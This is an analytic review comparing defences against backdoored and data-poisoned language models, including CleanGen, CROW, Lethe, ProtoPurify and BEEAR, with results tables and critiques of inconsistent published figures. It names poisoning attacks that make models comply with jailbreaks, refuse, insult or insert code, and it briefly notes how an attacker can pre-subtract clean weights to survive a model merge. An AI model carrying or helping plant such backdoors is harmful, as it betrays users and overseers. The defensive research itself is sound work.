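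CleanGen's 42-point reduction is far too large to be due to chance. The unpoisoned model complies with about 26% of these harmful requests when the trigger is present, so the backdoor added 58 points and CleanGen removed nearly three-quarters of that increase.

### What the table leaves out

CleanGen's jailbreak result is hard to interpret because the table doesn't include ASR for untriggered requests after a defence is applied. Without a defence, the poisoned models complied with about a third of harmful requests even when the trigger was absent. If CleanGen also lowered that rate, part of its success comes from making the model more cautious in general.

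Perplexity can't show how temperature search affects the text the model writes. It measures how well the model predicts existing text, and temperature search doesn't change the model, so perplexity with temperature search is identical to the undefended value for all ten backdoors.

Li and colleagues chose a temperature of 3.0 for the refusal backdoors. In the earlier example, the right token's probability fell from 0.90 to 0.09 at a temperature of 2, and at 3.0 it would fall to 0.02. Unless the software also limits sampling to a few likely tokens, the output will be nearly gibberish, which lowers ASR without helping the user.

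The tuning was also uneven. Li and colleagues searched temperatures from 0 to 3.0 and used the best one for each task, which was 0.5 for jailbreaking. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does wouldn't know which task's temperature to use. CROW had the same strength setting, $\alpha = 11$, for both tasks, although its developers had chosen that value for refusal, so a different setting might have worked better against jailbreaks.

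### The same backdoors in two papers

Min and colleagues tested several of the same defences on refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their ASR without a defence matches BackdoorLLM's for all five attacks, so the two groups probably used the same poisoned models. Yige Li and Jun Sun also worked on both papers. Only CROW's results are similar in the two papers, although the other defences' results should be too if the models were the same. The table gives average triggered ASR in per cent.

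| Defence | BackdoorLLM | CROW paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.0 | 66.4 |
| INT4 quantization | 81.5 | 39.5 |
| CleanGen | 0.1 | 46.5 |
| CROW | 4.7 | 4.7 |

CleanGen comes first and INT4 last in BackdoorLLM, but INT4 does better than CleanGen in the CROW paper. Differences in setup might explain the conflict, but neither paper resolves it.

CleanGen's rates of 0.03% to 0.13% in BackdoorLLM also look suspicious. The refusal test set has only 200 instructions, so a single successful attack would give a rate of 0.5%. If the paper printed fractions as percentages, the true rates are 3% to 13%, with an average of 8.6%, and CleanGen would rank behind CROW. This is only a guess, because some of the paper's other refusal rates don't fit 200 prompts either.

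CROW has the more consistent results on these refusal backdoors, though both results come from overlapping research groups. In Li and Kim's test, which used full fine-tuning and a lower learning rate, the attack still succeeded 51% of the time after CROW was applied.

### How does RepGuard compare?

I found no direct comparison of RepGuard with both quantization and a decoding-time method. BackdoorLLM's table doesn't include RepGuard, and the abstract of *RepGuard* doesn't report the attack success rate without the trigger or name a competing defence.

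RepGuard's abstract claims a reduction of nearly 80% in attack success rate (ASR), which would be most impressive for jailbreak backdoors, where almost every defence in BackdoorLLM fails. From a starting ASR of 84%, that reduction would leave about 17% or less, whether it is relative or in percentage points. The unpoisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat has an ASR of 26%, so RepGuard would also have made the model more cautious than the original. Measuring ASR without the trigger and testing for needless refusals would show whether this had happened.

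Such a comparison would have to start from the poisoned dataset rather than a trained model, because RepGuard acts during training. Researchers would train one model normally, apply quantization and CleanGen to it, and train another on the same data with RepGuard. They would also need to test both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning, because RepGuard did well only against clean-label poisoning in a later test.

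### Lethe: merging with a clean model

Two further comparisons include methods from earlier sections, but in both the researchers were also testing a defence of their own. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) considers a company that pays someone else to fine-tune a model. The company still has the original model and its training data, so it can fine-tune a small clean version itself and merge the two sets of weights.

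Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights. The outside provider's training adds a change $u$ for the ordinary task and a change $b$ for the backdoor, while the company's own training adds only $u'$. If the clean model gets a share $t$ in a simple weighted average, the result is

$$(1-t)(\theta_0+u+b)+t(\theta_0+u') = \theta_0+(1-t)u+tu'+(1-t)b.$$

If $u$ and $u'$ are similar, the merged model keeps nearly all of the task change but only a fraction $1-t$ of the backdoor change. A model's behaviour isn't proportional to its weights, so halving $b$ may weaken the backdoor by much more or much less than half. Lethe uses a curved version of this average, which should give almost the same result as the ordinary one when both models were trained from the same starting point. Both versions had the same overall score in the paper's tests.

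Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of important words to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. The definitions contribute little. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and attack on chat prompts, ASR was 43% without a defence, 39% with definitions alone, 5% with merging alone and 4% with both.

The comparison covers five models, from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. For chat, GPT-4o judged whether triggered answers were harmful. In the code test, the attacker aimed to make the model add a line of code. The DTBA attack spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation. The table gives the average triggered attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, over all five models for chat and three for code.

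| Backdoor | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Speculative decoding | CleanGen | BEEAR | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTBA, chat | 60.6 | 27.7 | 53.7 | 27.6 | 13.4 | 8.9 |
| AutoPoison, chat | 30.6 | 3.7 | 28.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| VPI, chat | 39.2 | 4.6 | 39.0 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| VPI, code | 27.3 | 19.7 | 27.7 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

(For GPT-J, one of the five models, the comparison gives Lethe 0.3% on DTBA and 0.2% on VPI, but the paper's ablation table gives 3% and 2%. With those values, Lethe's averages would be 9.4% and 1.8%.)

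Lethe has the lowest average for the chat backdoors, but its lead over CleanGen is small except on DTBA. CleanGen matches or beats Lethe in 6 of the 18 individual tests. The chat test set has only 100 examples, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

CleanGen's high average ASR on DTBA comes from two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, where it leaves ASR at 52% and 57%. On the other three, it leaves 9% to 11%. This is likely because CleanGen needs a reference model with the same tokenizer, and one from the GPT-2 era may have little safety training. The reference model would then give harmful answers a high probability, and CleanGen would leave them in place.

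This is also a fairly direct comparison between a decoding-time method, CleanGen, and one that works through hidden states, BEEAR. CleanGen has a lower ASR in nine tests, BEEAR in five, and they tie in four. Neither did much damage to ordinary chat. GPT-4o approved 89% of untriggered answers with CleanGen, 87% with BEEAR, 89% with Lethe and 87% with no defence. Lethe did worse in one case, on DeepSeek-R1 with AutoPoison, where it cut ASR from 5% to zero but also cut approval from 93% to 79%.

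On Llama-2, BEEAR and Lethe each took about 20 minutes to prepare for the chat tests. CleanGen took about 105 minutes, presumably to train its reference model, and then needed 10% to 20% longer than Lethe to answer the test prompts.

The paper also tests backdoors that change a classifier's label, but it leaves CleanGen out of these tests. CBA, the composite attack on which BackdoorLLM's CTBA is based, had an average ASR of 38% with BEEAR and 4% with Lethe over ten combinations of model and dataset. BEEAR did much better against backdoors written directly into the weights, with an average ASR of 9%, compared with 2% for Lethe.

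An attacker who expects the merge can partly counter it by subtracting a clean model's weights in advance. On Llama-2, this raised the attack success rate after Lethe from 3% to 15%.

### ProtoPurify: removing a typical backdoor change

In February 2026, much the same group proposed ProtoPurify, a method that doesn't need the company's training data (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Plato's Form*). Like Li and Kim, they plant many backdoors and compare each poisoned model with one trained on the same data without the poison. They then average the weight differences for each dataset to get several "prototypes" of how a backdoor changes the weights. The defender picks the prototype most similar to the difference in weights between the suspect model and its base model.

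ProtoPurify divides that change into a part to keep and a part to suppress, much as disentanglement methods divide a hidden state. For each weight matrix, let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the suspect and base models, and let $\Delta P$ be the matching piece of the prototype. Singular value decomposition writes $\Delta W$ as a sum of simple matrices, and each gets a score for how strongly it aligns with the prototype:

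$$\Delta W = \sum_i \lambda_i\,a_i b_i^{\top}, \qquad c_i = \left|\langle \Delta P,\,a_i b_i^{\top}\rangle\right|.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the strength of component $i$, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. If $c_i$ is unusually high, ProtoPurify replaces $\lambda_i$ with $(1-\alpha)\lambda_i$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a suspicious component keeps a tenth of its strength. The method does not change the lowest layers, because doing so does more harm to ordinary performance.

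The method needs the comparison with a clean-trained model. When Chen and colleagues built prototypes from the poisoned models' total weight changes instead, accuracy fell to 24% or less on Emotion, a dataset of short messages, and ASR stayed between 46% and 74% on film reviews. The total change includes ordinary learning as well as the backdoor, so removing it damages both.

The main tests cover five classification datasets and four attacks on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, plus three chat attacks on each model. The values below are averages of the individual results. Each cell gives ASR on triggered prompts, then performance on clean prompts, both in per cent.

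| Defence | Llama-3-8B, classification | Mistral-7B, classification | Both models, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 / 82.4 | 93.8 / 82.7 | 83.0 / 88.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 24.3 / 50.4 | 20.8 / 41.7 | 13.4 / 85.3 |
| BEEAR | 13.9 / 73.7 | 18.3 / 74.9 | 11.5 / 89.6 |
| CROW | 35.5 / 65.1 | 45.0 / 65.7 | 24.3 / 74.3 |
| Lethe | 25.7 / 68.1 | 36.1 / 61.2 | 26.5 / 82.9 |
| ProtoPurify | 10.1 / 80.9 | 14.3 / 80.2 | 7.7 / 91.5 |

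ProtoPurify has the best average in every column, but the abstract's claim that it reduces the attack success rate to below 10% is too strong. The rate fell below 10% in only 16 of the 40 classification tests, and one backdoor still succeeded 33% of the time.

The chat results are the most interesting because the prototypes came from classification tasks. In Li and Kim's experiments, by contrast, a signature from an insult backdoor barely weakened a refusal backdoor. Averaging over many attacks may give a more general picture of how backdoors change weights. But the two methods also remove different things, and neither paper tests the other's method.

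The results in the fine-tuning row may be unreliable. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, fine-tuning left Llama-3-8B with 2% accuracy for one backdoor. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid labels, which would make its low ASR meaningless. This could happen if the researchers fine-tuned on data from another task, which would fit their assumption that the defender has no data from the right one. The two models also have the same eight fine-tuning values for film reviews, which suggests a copying error.

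The same lack of task data may explain why Lethe does much worse in *Plato's Form* than in its own paper. Against CBA on Emotion with Llama-3-8B, *Lethe* reports an ASR of 1.7% and an accuracy of 91%. *Plato's Form* reports 10.5% and 73% for the same defence, although six of its seven authors also worked on Lethe.

CROW's results also vary widely, from about 5% on refusal backdoors in its own paper to 35% and 45% on classification here. The attacks and models differ, and researchers also have less reason to tune a competing method than their own. BEEAR had the second-lowest ASR on chat, and the second-lowest on classification among the defences that keep accuracy above 70%. Because it was tested here as a competing method, these results are more informative than any method's first place in its own paper. However, BEEAR requires the defender to know roughly what output the attacker wants,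 and it failed on clean-label backdoors in the later cross-test.

Neither *Lethe* nor *Plato's Form* compares its method with quantization, and the main tests in *Plato's Form* include no decoding-time defence.

### What each approach needs

The last column of this table describes experimental results, which often cover only a few models and triggers.

| Approach | What the defender needs | When it acts | Cost | Backdoors it has stopped in tests |
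|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepGuard | Control of training and the possibly poisoned data | During training | Extra training work, amount unclear | Refusal and jailbreak in its own tests; later clean-label but not dirty-label |
| CAFT | Control of training, a clean base model, planted backdoors and an SAE | During training | Finding features again for each base model | Jailbreak, biased answers and wrong labels; refusal less reliably |
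| Clamping SAE features | Model internals, an SAE, a reference model, clean texts and enough triggered inputs | While the model reads a prompt | Extra computation for every prompt | Dirty-label and clean-label backdoors in classification-style tests |
| NEEDLE | Weights, the trigger and examples of refused and answered harmful requests | Once, after training | No extra time per answer; sometimes weaker refusals | Insults, refusals and inserted code |
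| BEEAR | Weights, about 700 examples and a good idea of the unwanted output | Once, after training | About 6 minutes in its own test | Jailbreak and insecure code; mostly fails on clean-label |
| CROW | Weights, about 100 clean examples and a suitable strength setting | Once, after training | Under 4 minutes in its own test; some loss of helpfulness | Insults, refusals and inserted code; not jailbreak or clean-label |
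| Li and Kim's method | Weights, clean examples and planted backdoors with similar behaviour | Once, after training | Twelve training runs, then fine-tuning | Insults and refusals |
| Locphylax | Weights and clean data from the affected task | Once, after training | Two stages of training | Wrong labels and some harmful answers |
| ProtoPurify | Weights, the base model and a pool of planted backdoors | Once, after training | 5 to 10 minutes per model, after building the pool | Wrong labels and harmful chat answers |
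| Lethe | Weights, the base model and clean task data | Once, after training, plus additions to prompts | About 20 to 35 minutes | Wrong labels, harmful chat answers and inserted code |
| INT4 quantization | Weights | Once, after training | Saves memory; may slightly reduce helpfulness | No ordinary backdoor consistently |
| QuantGuard and ReQOR | Full-precision weights and harmless examples | Before quantization (QuantGuard) or on the quantized model (ReQOR) | Calibration; ReQOR also uses extra memory | Backdoors that quantization activates |
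| Temperature search | Control of sampling, and the trigger to choose a setting | At every token | Possibly unreadable text | Refusals, partly, at a temperature of 3.0 |
| CleanGen | Token probabilities and a trusted reference model with the same tokenizer | At every token | A second model in memory and 1.2 to 1.5 times the generation time | Insults, inserted code and brand promotion; jailbreak partly; refusal results conflict |
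| ConfGuard | Token probabilities | During generation | Almost no extra time; false alarms | Detects long, fixed outputs but doesn't repair the answer |
| BEAT | Only the model's text and a harmful request that it refuses | Before the model answers | Ten short extra responses per prompt; false alarms | Detects jailbreak backdoors but doesn't repair the answer |
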